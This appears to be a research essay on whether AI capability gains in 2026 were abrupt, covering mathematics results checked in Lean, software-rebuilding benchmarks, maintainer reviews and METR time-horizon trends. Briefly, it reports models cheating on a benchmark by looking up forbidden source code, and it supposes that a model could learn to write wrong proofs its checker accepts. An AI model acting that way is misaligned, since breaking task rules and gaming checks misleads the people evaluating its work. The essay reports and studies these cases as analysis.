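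Smaller models have not caught up on the games. ARC Prize lists Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, which consists of static puzzles, but at 2.55% on the games. Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 61.3% on the puzzles and 2.82% on the games. To do well in a game, a model has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and carry out a plan. Gradual improvement in each of these could look like a sudden improvement in the total score, as with other tasks that have many steps.

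The accuracy of the verifier can't explain these differences, because every one of these games could detect a win perfectly and with almost no computation. Chess programs stayed within about five years of their trend, Go programs moved roughly a decade ahead of theirs, and Montezuma's Revenge remained difficult for years until programs used a better method of exploring. The amount of earlier work on a game seems to matter more, as does whether a new method arrives together with a much larger budget. How often a weak player earns any reward also matters, and it is the only one of these factors that depends on how the game keeps score.

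## Was the surge in AI mathematics an abrupt jump?

In January 2026, AI systems were solving minor open problems that known methods could solve. In November, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The proof checker Lean can confirm a finished proof as mechanically as a chess program detects checkmate. It is harder to tell whether AI's progress was abrupt, and how much of it depended on the checker.

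### From olympiad medals to the Riemann hypothesis

Most of the dates in this table come from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026). Liu is a mathematician at Stanford who also builds AI systems that look for proofs.

| Date | Result | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Mostly Lean |
| July 2025 | Gold-medal level at the olympiad | Human graders |
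| January 2026 | Solution to Erdős problem 728 | Lean |
| May 2026 | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | Nine mathematicians |
| July 2026 | Disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions | Isabelle, another proof checker |
| August 2026 | Results on ten open problems | Lean, for all ten |
| October 2026 | Results on 372 open problems | Lean, for fewer than half |
| November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Lean |

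The olympiad sets six problems for some of the world's best secondary-school students. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of gold. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes one of them, AlphaProof, as a reinforcement-learning agent that works in Lean. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached gold level, scoring 35 points with a model that wrote its proofs in English. Aristotle, a Lean system from Harmonic, also reached gold level on that year's problems.

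The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions, and a website tracks which of them remain open. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), number 728 was the first that an AI was recognized as solving on its own, with no earlier solution in the literature. GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an argument, and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof on January 6. Number 397 was also credited to AI, but it turned out to match a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.

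The unit distance problem was much more important. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model used algebraic number theory to find arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Days later, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof.

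In August, OpenAI's Astra model, then unreleased, produced ten more results. One was the first example of a non-sofic group, meaning a group that finite permutations can't approximate. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, ranks the question of whether such groups exist among the most important in group theory. Another of the ten results solved a problem that he had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime.

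On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the results are full solutions by OpenAI's count, and another 27% settle special cases. One of the results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, finding even slightly better approximate answers than the standard methods give is as hard as solving the hardest problems in NP. On November 20, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

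### What forecasters expected

In their 2021 discussion, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated the chance that an AI would earn a gold-medal score in at least one math olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano, who expects smoother progress than Yudkowsky does, put it below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

The 2025 result therefore favours Yudkowsky's view by a factor of about two. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give Yudkowsky's about a two in three chance. This modest update is more about timing than abruptness, since an AI can win gold earlier than expected without a sudden jump in ability. The best AI score the year before was one point short of gold, so the last step was small. Christiano also gave only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those contests, and both 2025 models missed the sixth problem, which is usually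 the hardest.

The research results of 2026 seem to have surprised mathematicians more, though few had given odds beforehand. In October, OpenAI's model proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined proving the weaker version without also proving the full hypothesis. Such surprise is hard to interpret, because people can be as surprised by a steep trend they hadn't extrapolated as by a break in a trend.

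### How large was the jump?

For the Riemann hypothesis, the AI Impacts formula gives an extreme answer. Mathematicians have a formula for roughly how many primes lie below a number x, and the hypothesis concerns how far off that formula can be. It does so through the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which that function equals zero. If none of these has a real part above some number a, then

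error in the count of primes ≤ roughly x^a

Before October 2026, nobody had proved such a bound for any a below 1. OpenAI's model proved it for a = 7/8, and the full hypothesis gives a = 1/2, the lowest possible value. For primes below 10^16, the possible error is around 10^14 when a = 7/8 and around 10^8 when a = 1/2. Because a had not moved in more than a century, no number of years at the earlier rate of progress would have lowered it.

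This is a jump in mathematical knowledge, but it doesn't follow that AI ability jumped too. The value of a can't change until someone has a complete proof, just as sixteen years of improvement in aeroplanes didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic by air or sea before one could make the crossing. Progress towards solving open problems is generally hidden in this way, because they are the ones people have failed to solve. A model slightly weaker than the best mathematicians would solve almost none apart from neglected ones, while a slightly stronger model might solve hundreds.

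djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, describes frontier models as recently superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. A few years earlier, people mocked such models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. The post calls the effect on mathematicians unprecedented in the history of science, and suggests AlphaGo's effect on Go professionals as perhaps the closest comparison. The two records also look alike, since famous open problems, like matches against Go professionals, showed almost no progress until AI suddenly succeeded.

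Tests that include problems people have already solved show more clearly how the models improved. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians ran the first round of First Proof, using ten unpublished lemmas from their own research. Experts judged about five of the solutions from an internal OpenAI model correct, and six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports on a second round in June, with ten new problems, stricter rules and only publicly available models. The best system solved six or seven, which looks like continuous progress rather than a leap. The comparison is rough, because February's top scores came from models that weren't publicly available, and public models did far worse in that round.

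The June results also show how much a model's performance depends on the software around it. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five problems alone. The winning system used the same model but let it consult a "council" of other models when it was stuck. Liu describes a similar case from September. Three mathematicians tried over many rounds to guide GPT-6 Astra to a proof in algebraic geometry and failed, but a system that ran seven copies of the model in parallel found one in 20 hours without help. The date AI first solves a problem may therefore depend on when somebody builds the right system as well as on when the model becomes good enough.

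The October release also makes the surge look more abrupt than it was, because OpenAI published everything at once. The manuscripts that Aaronson (2026) links to in *The Mathocalypse* are dated September 23 to October 5, though he calls October 6 surely one of the biggest days in mathematical history. Mathematicians' use of AI also rose quickly, but over months. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, doubling about every six weeks. Part of that rise may reflect greater openness about using AI.

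This evidence fits a steep rise in ability that passed the level of the open problems during 2026. The rise may also have become steeper, since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came only 318 days after the proof of problem 728. But we have no scale for measuring how much harder the Riemann hypothesis was, so we can't calculate a rate of progress. First Proof's two rounds ended by June, before the largest results, so they can't rule out a jump of several months' progress between June and October.

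### Announced successes and a controlled test

Terence Tao raised a more basic problem in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. He said most of the evidence consists of announcements made outside controlled conditions. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, lists four weaknesses he identified. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out the cost. Outsiders can't tell how much mathematicians helped, and it may be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

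The October release is the best answer to the first objection. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it had results on about 9% and full solutions to about 6%. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%, presumably on easier or more carefully chosen problems. Such rates mean little unless we know how the problems were chosen. In one search through 700 Erdős problems listed as open, an AI system settled 13. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating this as a success rate, because some of the 13 were existing solutions the system had found in the literature, and nobody had confirmed that all 700 were still open.

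OpenAI's answer on cost is incomplete. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. That average covers only successes. The model tried almost 11 problems for each result, so if failures cost as much as successes, each result cost about $1,000 to $11,000. The weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis did not come from the standard procedure and probably cost much more.

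Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This would leave little room for hidden human guidance, but OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results. The statement also doesn't cover November, when Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis.

The release leaves the fourth objection mostly unanswered. Nobody had a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for a model to copy, but a model may still combine published ideas or pick up unpublished ones. After the August results, researchers in the field suggested that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work.

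Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth weakness, which matters most for measuring a jump. Companies rarely run older models on the same problems, so nobody knows when models first became able to solve them. FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, addresses this by giving every system the same problems and the same budget. Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose 68 interesting and difficult problems from the 652 still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help, for at most $300 a problem. In the first results, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and four other systems solved none.

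Two problems are too few to show a clear lead over any one competitor. A system with the same underlying success rate as GPT-6 Astra would score zero about 13% of the time. It is much less likely that all four competitors scored zero by bad luck, so GPT-6 Astra was probably better than at least some of them.

The low scores also depend on which problems were still unsolved. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026) had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems in May, also in Lean and for a few hundred dollars each. That is 2.5%, almost the same rate as GPT-6 Astra's. But by August the easiest problems had dropped off the list, and Bloom had chosen hard ones from the remainder, so a similar score suggests a stronger system. The benchmark will be more useful for measuring abruptness as later models attempt the same 68 problems, because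 their scores could distinguish a gradual rise from a sudden one, which a series of announcements can't do.

### What checked the proofs?

Leech and colleagues say that 42% of the results in the October release had a complete certificate, meaning a formal Lean proof of the whole result. This is the best figure for complete proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) says that about 45% of the papers had "some Lean code", but this is a looser standard, applied a month later, by which time OpenAI may have added more. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counts 162 verified manuscripts, which is 22% of the 722 papers but 44% of the 372 problems, so the article probably counted problems.

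Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. This is easy for the weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is nine lines long and uses the standard Lean library's definition of the zeta function. This check was harder for a result that OpenAI released in September, about fluid equations with an added outside force, and critics disputed whether the formal statement matched the original problem. Xena recommends several tests for AI-written Lean code and notes that nobody had yet run them systematically on the October results.

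Once the statement is right, Lean can check proofs that no one could referee. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note. Reading those lines nonstop at one per second would take more than six months. Models now also do most of the translation of proofs into Lean. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that translated two papers on Erdős problems into about 27,000 lines of Lean, after Aristotle had failed on both.

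Some results are even simpler to check. The Jacobian conjecture says that a certain kind of polynomial map can never send two different points to the same place. A computer can check a proposed counterexample with just some algebra, and researchers confirmed this one in Isabelle within a day. By contrast, Howlett reports that reviewing a proof usually takes six months or more.

More than half of the October results had no complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error, and 14 others needed repairs. Liu's group tested a model-based checker, OSVerify, on eleven OpenAI preprints. In each preprint it found a nontrivial mistake that OpenAI's own review had missed, although the main conclusions still held after correction. The selection process therefore let through many flawed arguments, even if few of the theorems were false.

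Much less is known about training. OpenAI's announcement does not explain how the company scored written proofs while training the model, or how much it used Lean to do so. Systems that use trained models to write proofs often have other models criticize a draft and send it back for another try. A company could use similar verdicts as training rewards, but they would be much less reliable than Lean's.

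Liu's figures for OSVerify give an idea of how hard it is to detect wrong solutions. One test used 94 attempted solutions to First Proof problems, 59 of them wrong. Each checker had to accept at least 95% of the right solutions and was scored on the share of wrong ones it rejected. A single model could not meet the 95% requirement without accepting everything. A vote among 16 copies rejected 36% of the wrong solutions. OSVerify, which uses one model to propose errors and another to check whether each is real, rejected 58%, or 62% after training on labelled examples of errors. The models in these tests were deliberately weak, so the best current checkers are surely better.

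Even the 62% checker would be nearly useless for sorting proofs of hard open problems. If a model wrote proofs for 4,000 problems and 9% were right, only about a fifth of the proofs the checker accepted would be right. The checker might still work for training, unless the model learned to write the kinds of wrong proof it tends to accept.

A cheap, exact checker was available throughout the surge, but it is unclear how much of the surge it caused. Tsoukalas and colleagues give the clearest evidence that it helps models find proofs. Their basic agent, which alternated between writing proofs and checking them in Lean, solved the same Erdős problems as their best system, although it cost more on the hardest ones. But the 2025 gold medals and the unit distance result came from models that wrote ordinary proofs for people to check. Lean may have helped people trust AI proofs as much as it helped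 models find them.

### Which problems fell, and what no checker scores

Ease of checking might also explain which problems AI solved first. Gowers observed in August that almost all the most famous problems AI had solved were solved by counterexamples, including the Jacobian and unit distance conjectures. He doubted that counterexamples were a clean category. One famous theorem is that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Its negation is that for every number N, some larger odd number is not such a sum. The proof of the theorem supplies an N for which this fails, so one could technically call the proof a counterexample to the negation, though no mathematician would.

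The pattern had weakened by October, when only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples. Gowers had also argued that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, their speed would already have produced a flood of results. That many results did appear two months later, but they were answers to problems that people had already stated.

Answering such questions is only part of research. Liu divides research into six stages: discovering phenomena and proposing conjectures, solving problems, verifying solutions, understanding why they work, communicating them, and applying them. A proof checker can score only the third stage directly and the second indirectly. Even during problem solving, it can confirm that an intermediate result is true but not that it is useful. One of Liu's systems proved 3,157 intermediate facts during a five-day run, and the final theorem needed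 499 of them. In the 20-hour run in algebraic geometry, a later system proved 273 facts and used four. Both systems relied on a model to check each fact, but Lean would have had the same limitation.

Another of Liu's cases shows that solving a problem can leave useful work undone. Mathematicians asked an AI system to prove or disprove a conjecture about certain polynomials, and it found a counterexample in five hours. The mathematicians then worked out why the counterexample existed, turned the explanation into a general method, and used that method to refute a second conjecture. The system had done what they asked, but it had not identified the connection to the second conjecture.

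In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. By that standard, the October release was unfinished. Aaronson wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward the Unique Games Conjecture for years but found the paper impossible to read without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining how its argument got around known impossibility results, and Lean, which checks only whether a proof is correct, does not test for such explanations.

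Models can also contribute to the stages that are harder to check. Two mathematicians had related results on a problem about networks and another about billiards, and they suspected that a common framework might cover both problems. They put the idea to one of Liu's systems, and in under an hour it wrote a manuscript built on a definition that covered both. One of the mathematicians had thought of looking for a framework, and the two then spent several days making the proof clearer.

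## Does AI do better on software tasks that are easier to check?

Mathematicians can't easily isolate what Lean contributed to the surge, because models wrote good proofs both with and without it. Software allows a closer comparison, since the same models attempt both jobs that are easy to check and jobs that are not. Programmers can test some jobs almost completely, such as rebuilding a program so that it produces the same output as the original. Other jobs depend on design and taste, such as organizing code that other people will maintain for years.

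### A twentyfold gap

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt had seen no very large jumps in AI's programming ability. By April 2026, he thought he had badly underestimated AI's ability on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no ideas beyond those already on the internet. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimated that public models have a 50% time horizon on such tasks of between a month and several years of human work, if the AI can spend roughly what the human work would cost. That is about 20 times the horizon on METR's task suite. He had expected the ratio to be about four, and he now thought it could plausibly be well over 100.

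The low end of Greenblatt's range is easy to reproduce. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reprints METR's data, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours. Twenty times that is 240 hours, or six working weeks. At the rate Greenblatt gives for 2025, one doubling every three and a half months, a twentyfold gap equals about 15 months of progress and a fourfold gap equals about seven months.

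Greenblatt's evidence was a handful of large projects. Claude had written a C compiler, which turns C code into machine instructions, almost entirely on its own. Greenblatt built a system to coordinate AI agents and gave it two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One program matched or nearly matched a commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. Both had low-quality code. He had spent an hour or two writing instructions, and he had to remind the agents to keep going when they treated the work as finished too early.

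He also tried an AI research task that was just as easy to check but needed better ideas. The agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress on it, mostly by trying small adjustments, so a good checker was not enough to produce months of work. All these figures are one person's judgments about projects he chose not to identify. The agents also didn't finish the two large projects, and a time horizon is supposed to count completed tasks.

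The estimates are also much shorter if the work has to be reliable. For the end of 2026, Greenblatt predicted a 50% horizon of years to decades on these tasks, but a 90% horizon of hours or days. In METR's fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon also falls steeply, from 12 hours at 50% to 70 minutes at 80%. Extending the curve to 90% gives about 18 minutes, one fortieth of the 50% horizon. If the horizon on easily checked tasks fell by the same factor, 240 hours at 50% would become six hours at 90%.

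Trying again wouldn't close most of that gap. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help only with the last group.

### Who gets to run the checker?

Greenblatt explains the gap by ranking tasks according to who can check them:

1. Tasks that the AI can easily check for itself while it works.
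2. Tasks that a developer can check for training or evaluation, but that the AI can't easily check for itself.
3. Tasks that are harder for anyone to check.

A programming problem with hidden tests can belong in the middle group. The developer can score a thousand attempts and reward the good ones, but a model halfway through an attempt may not be able to check whether its program works. Greenblatt thinks performance drops most when the AI loses the ability to check its own work, and that losing the developer's check as well makes much less difference.

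A checker that the AI can run is still useful after training. The finished model can work on a new task for days, running tests and fixing whatever fails. It can write the tests itself, and a second AI can write another set to catch what the first set missed. Bad decisions along the way usually do little lasting damage. Greenblatt writes that he had not properly accounted for this added benefit beyond the one during training.

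Greenblatt's other estimates roughly fit the ranking. He thinks the time horizon on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies is a half or a third of that on METR's suite, and that this gap isn't growing quickly. It is much smaller than the twentyfold gap. But neither set of tasks falls entirely into one group. He attributes the larger gap partly to how well small repairs work on a task, and partly to METR's remaining unsolved tasks being unusual for software engineering. He expects a better system of agents to help somewhat on METR's tasks but not to close most of the gap.

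### Rebuilding whole programs

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, measures performance on large tasks that the AI can check for itself. A model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original on any input, read the documentation, and test its own version any number of times. The 25 programs include cryptography tools, bioinformatics software and interpreters for programming languages. To pass, the new program must reproduce the original's output exactly on every test. Epoch AI keeps about a third of the tests hidden, so a model can't pass by storing the expected outputs in a table.

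Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. The model's best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which strictly counts as a failure. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives the overall scores at the June 2026 launch as 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unsuccessful attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Every model failed on the most complex programs.

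The models' training data probably included the source code of most of these programs, since they are open source. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed to rebuild others they seemed to have memorized. Memorization probably doesn't explain most of the result, but it may have helped.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a similar benchmark, produced a very different score. It also required models to rebuild programs from the documentation and a working copy, but showed them none of the tests.

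| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the model can run | About two thirds | None |
| Limit on each attempt | Usually 1 billion tokens (word fragments), no time limit | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
| Solved by Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of ProgramBench's programs. Greenblatt's ranking predicts a drop when the AI loses access to the checker, but that may not fully explain this result, because the model could still have compared its program with the original and written its own tests. It also stopped after an average of 93 steps, at a cost of $3.81, with most of its allowance unused, and a checker is of little use to a model that stops early. Taking more steps wasn't enough by itself, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 took five times as many and did slightly worse.

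ProgramBench also includes some very large programs, such as the video software FFmpeg. A fair test of the ranking would give one model the same programs and budget in every attempt, but show it the tests in only half of them. Six days after the paper's date, Lieret (2026) announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that a model had fully solved a task for the first time.

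Both benchmarks cut off internet access. When Yang and colleagues allowed it in a separate experiment, a panel of AI judges flagged three of the four models for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly by looking up the source code, which the instructions had forbidden. The judges often disagreed, so the exact rates are uncertain.

### Easy to check, or easy to split up?

A commenter on Greenblatt's post offered another explanation for the long horizons, which is that rebuilding a program is easy to divide among many people. A programmer new to the project could pick one failing test, run the original program to see what it should do, write the missing code, and rerun the other tests to check that nothing else broke. A large team could finish the job even if each member stayed for only a few days. Searching for security flaws is also easy to divide, because different people can look in different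 places.

The commenter proposed measuring a task by how long each worker would have to spend on it if plenty of workers were available. By that measure, a program that takes one person many months might count as a task of a few days or a week. A 40-hour week is only about three times the 12 hours that METR measured for Opus 4.6, so most of the twentyfold gap would disappear. METR already applies a limited version of this rule, counting a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's version doesn't cover the parts of a program because they depend too much on one another.

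Greenblatt broadly agreed, and thought a length of a few days was reasonably likely on the new measure. He noted that his estimates assumed a budget of 1% to 100% of the cost of human labour, so the AI could not make up for weak ability with unlimited attempts. He also thought an AI able to do a week's work in such a team could have more practical effect, particularly on AI research, than one would expect from an ordinary one-week horizon.

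The two explanations are hard to separate because tests help make the work easy to split. Without them, a newcomer would have to understand much more of the program before changing anything safely. But good tests don't make every task easy to split. Greenblatt says that software built around difficult algorithms, or running on many computers at once, is much harder to build through small improvements. His own research task was easy to check, but the AI still made only about a week of progress on it instead of months. Easy checking therefore seems to lengthen the time horizon most when a long series of small repairs can lead to a solution.

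The commenter also predicted that a huge team working this way would make many mistakes in whatever the tests didn't cover, and would write code that was hard to maintain. Programs written by AI seem to have these faults. Yang and colleagues found that models tended to put a whole program into one file and write longer functions than human programmers do, neither of which would show up in a test of the program's output.

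### What the maintainers would accept

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 proposed changes written by five AI models. The changes were meant to fix problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automatic tests. For the main comparison, the maintainers saw only changes that had passed the tests, and they were not told whether a person or an AI had written each one.

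The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. METR treated that rate as a perfect score, so a model would get an adjusted score of 50% if maintainers approved 34% of its changes. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Across all attempts, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic ones, with a standard error of 2.7.

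The speed claim requires that gap to be growing, but there is only weak evidence that it was. Scores on the automatic tests rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that had been the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster.

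Maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes suggest that code quality may improve after correctness does. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the share of changes that maintainers accepted barely rose, but many more changes failed only because of poor code quality. From Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the improvement was mostly in code quality.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because they got a single attempt and no feedback, while human programmers normally revise their work after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. But the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask for, and the changes were small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions. METR's *Research update towards reconciling slowdown with time horizons* (2025) had looked at 18 larger tasks and found that agents often wrote working code that nobody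 could use as it stood, because of weak test coverage, formatting or general quality.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, and these tests may reject a different solution that is equally good. This seemed rare in METR's study, affecting one of 27 issues checked. Missing requirements are harder to fix. *Why Software Automation Is Hard* notes that employees often pick up expectations about speed, accessibility or security that nobody has written down. Some of these involve trade-offs, such as whether simpler code is worth a slightly longer loading time, and a test can't settle that until somebody sets a limit on loading time.

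Newer benchmarks try to write such expectations down. One example is *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task turning their standards into detailed grading criteria. A solution scores zero if it fails an essential criterion, and otherwise gets a weighted score. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Both scores were 9 to 11 points lower than on the previous version, and the six other models listed fell by 19 to 27 points. The tasks had become both larger and stricter, so it's unclear which change caused the drop. Criteria of this kind fall in the middle of Greenblatt's ranking because an AI developer could train on them but a model can't see them while working.

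A model that does well on checkable work doesn't necessarily have good taste. Opus 4.7, which led MirrorCode at launch, produced a "tasteful" solution to 18.1% of the tasks on a benchmark from Snorkel AI (2026), slightly behind two much cheaper models. Greenblatt thinks taste and judgment are improving much more slowly than general ability as an agent. He suggests that they depend mostly on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, except where developers have trained heavily on a particular kind of work.

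### A jump or a faster trend?

The twentyfold gap compares two kinds of task at one date, so it doesn't show whether progress was abrupt. Part of Greenblatt's surprise may have come from people starting to give models enough time and money to attempt large projects. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes an estimate by MirrorCode's developers that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% on it. A rise from about 30% to 56% in a year is fast, but it is not a jump from near zero.

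Greenblatt makes a stronger claim, that the horizon on these tasks is already growing faster than exponentially because agents can find and fix their own mistakes. This could make a horizon rise sharply once agents fix mistakes faster than they make them. But he doesn't have the series of measurements on such tasks needed to calculate how the growth rate is changing. If models had reached that stage on all easily checked software, they should also have managed MirrorCode's most complex programs, and in June they did not.

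Greenblatt mentions a "big jump" at the start of 2026, presumably Claude Opus 4.6. In METR's main series, the horizon for the best Claude model rose from 4.9 hours in November 2025 to 12 hours in February, or 1.3 doublings in about three months. If horizons were already doubling every three and a half months, Opus 4.6 was about six weeks ahead of the trend. Against the older trend of one doubling every seven months, it was six months ahead. At 80% reliability, the horizon rose only from 49 to 70 minutes, which was behind the faster trend.

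These small leads are well within the margin of error. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The upper bound is more than eleven times the lower, a gap equal to a full year of progress at the faster rate. METR warned in May that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR also explains that the 80% figures aren't independent evidence, because each model's curve has only two adjustable parameters, so results at one end affect the estimate at the other. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, with fewer than 1% of them faulty. In January, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

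The choice of tasks affects the trend too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR revised its task suite. The estimated horizon fell 57% for one early version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5, so the trend became steeper although neither model had changed. ErnestScribbler points to another possible bias, which can't be checked with the public data. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest programmers, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong.

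A lasting speed-up is easier to detect than a jump because it shows up across many models. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The slowdown had not arrived by METR's November update, for which Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, equivalent to tenfold a year. Progress on software tasks therefore seems to have been faster since about 2024, with no jump large enough to distinguish from the errors.

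The timing fits the spread of training on automatically scored tasks, but METR's chart can't confirm that automatic checking was the cause, because its main trend has no hard-to-check tasks to compare against. Developers can also train models on anything a machine can score, so METR's task suite may reflect the kinds of work the models were trained on.

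## Do checkable domains improve faster than those that need human judgment?

Testing whether checkable domains improve faster requires measurements of more kinds of work than METR's main chart covers. Epoch AI and METR have each compared trends across several tests, and since 2025 a few benchmarks have had people grade long or open-ended work. The fastest measured progress has been in mathematics, where checking is easy, but progress on some of the work graded by people has been about as fast as in programming.

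### Three trends that sped up and one that didn't

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speed-up in four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale
- METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale
- an index built from several mathematics tests
- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual data sets

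For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and checked how well each one predicted later models' results. It then added another data point and repeated the test. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. This is stricter than choosing the curve closest to the points, because a flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly.

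Progress on the first three measures sped up compared with a single straight line through the data since 2023. Two separate lines gave the best predictions across these measures, one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep as that of the other models.

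The jump is less certain than the speed-up, because several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well. The cause is also uncertain, because reasoning models arrived within a few months of heavier reinforcement learning and more computing per answer, and the study can't separate their effects.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give figures that allow a rough estimate of the jump's size. They describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which fits

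benchmark score = σ(α × (C − D))

to 1,324 results from 179 models. C is a model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with ability. GPT-4, from March 2023, had an ability of 1.60, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, had 1.81, a rise of about 0.17 a year. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, reached 2.16 that September. This was about 0.31 above the trend, or nearly two years of progress at the earlier rate. At 0.55 a year, the rate Ho and colleagues found for the best models over the whole period, the jump would be worth only about five months. Two models are a thin basis for an earlier rate, so the two-year figure could easily be too high.

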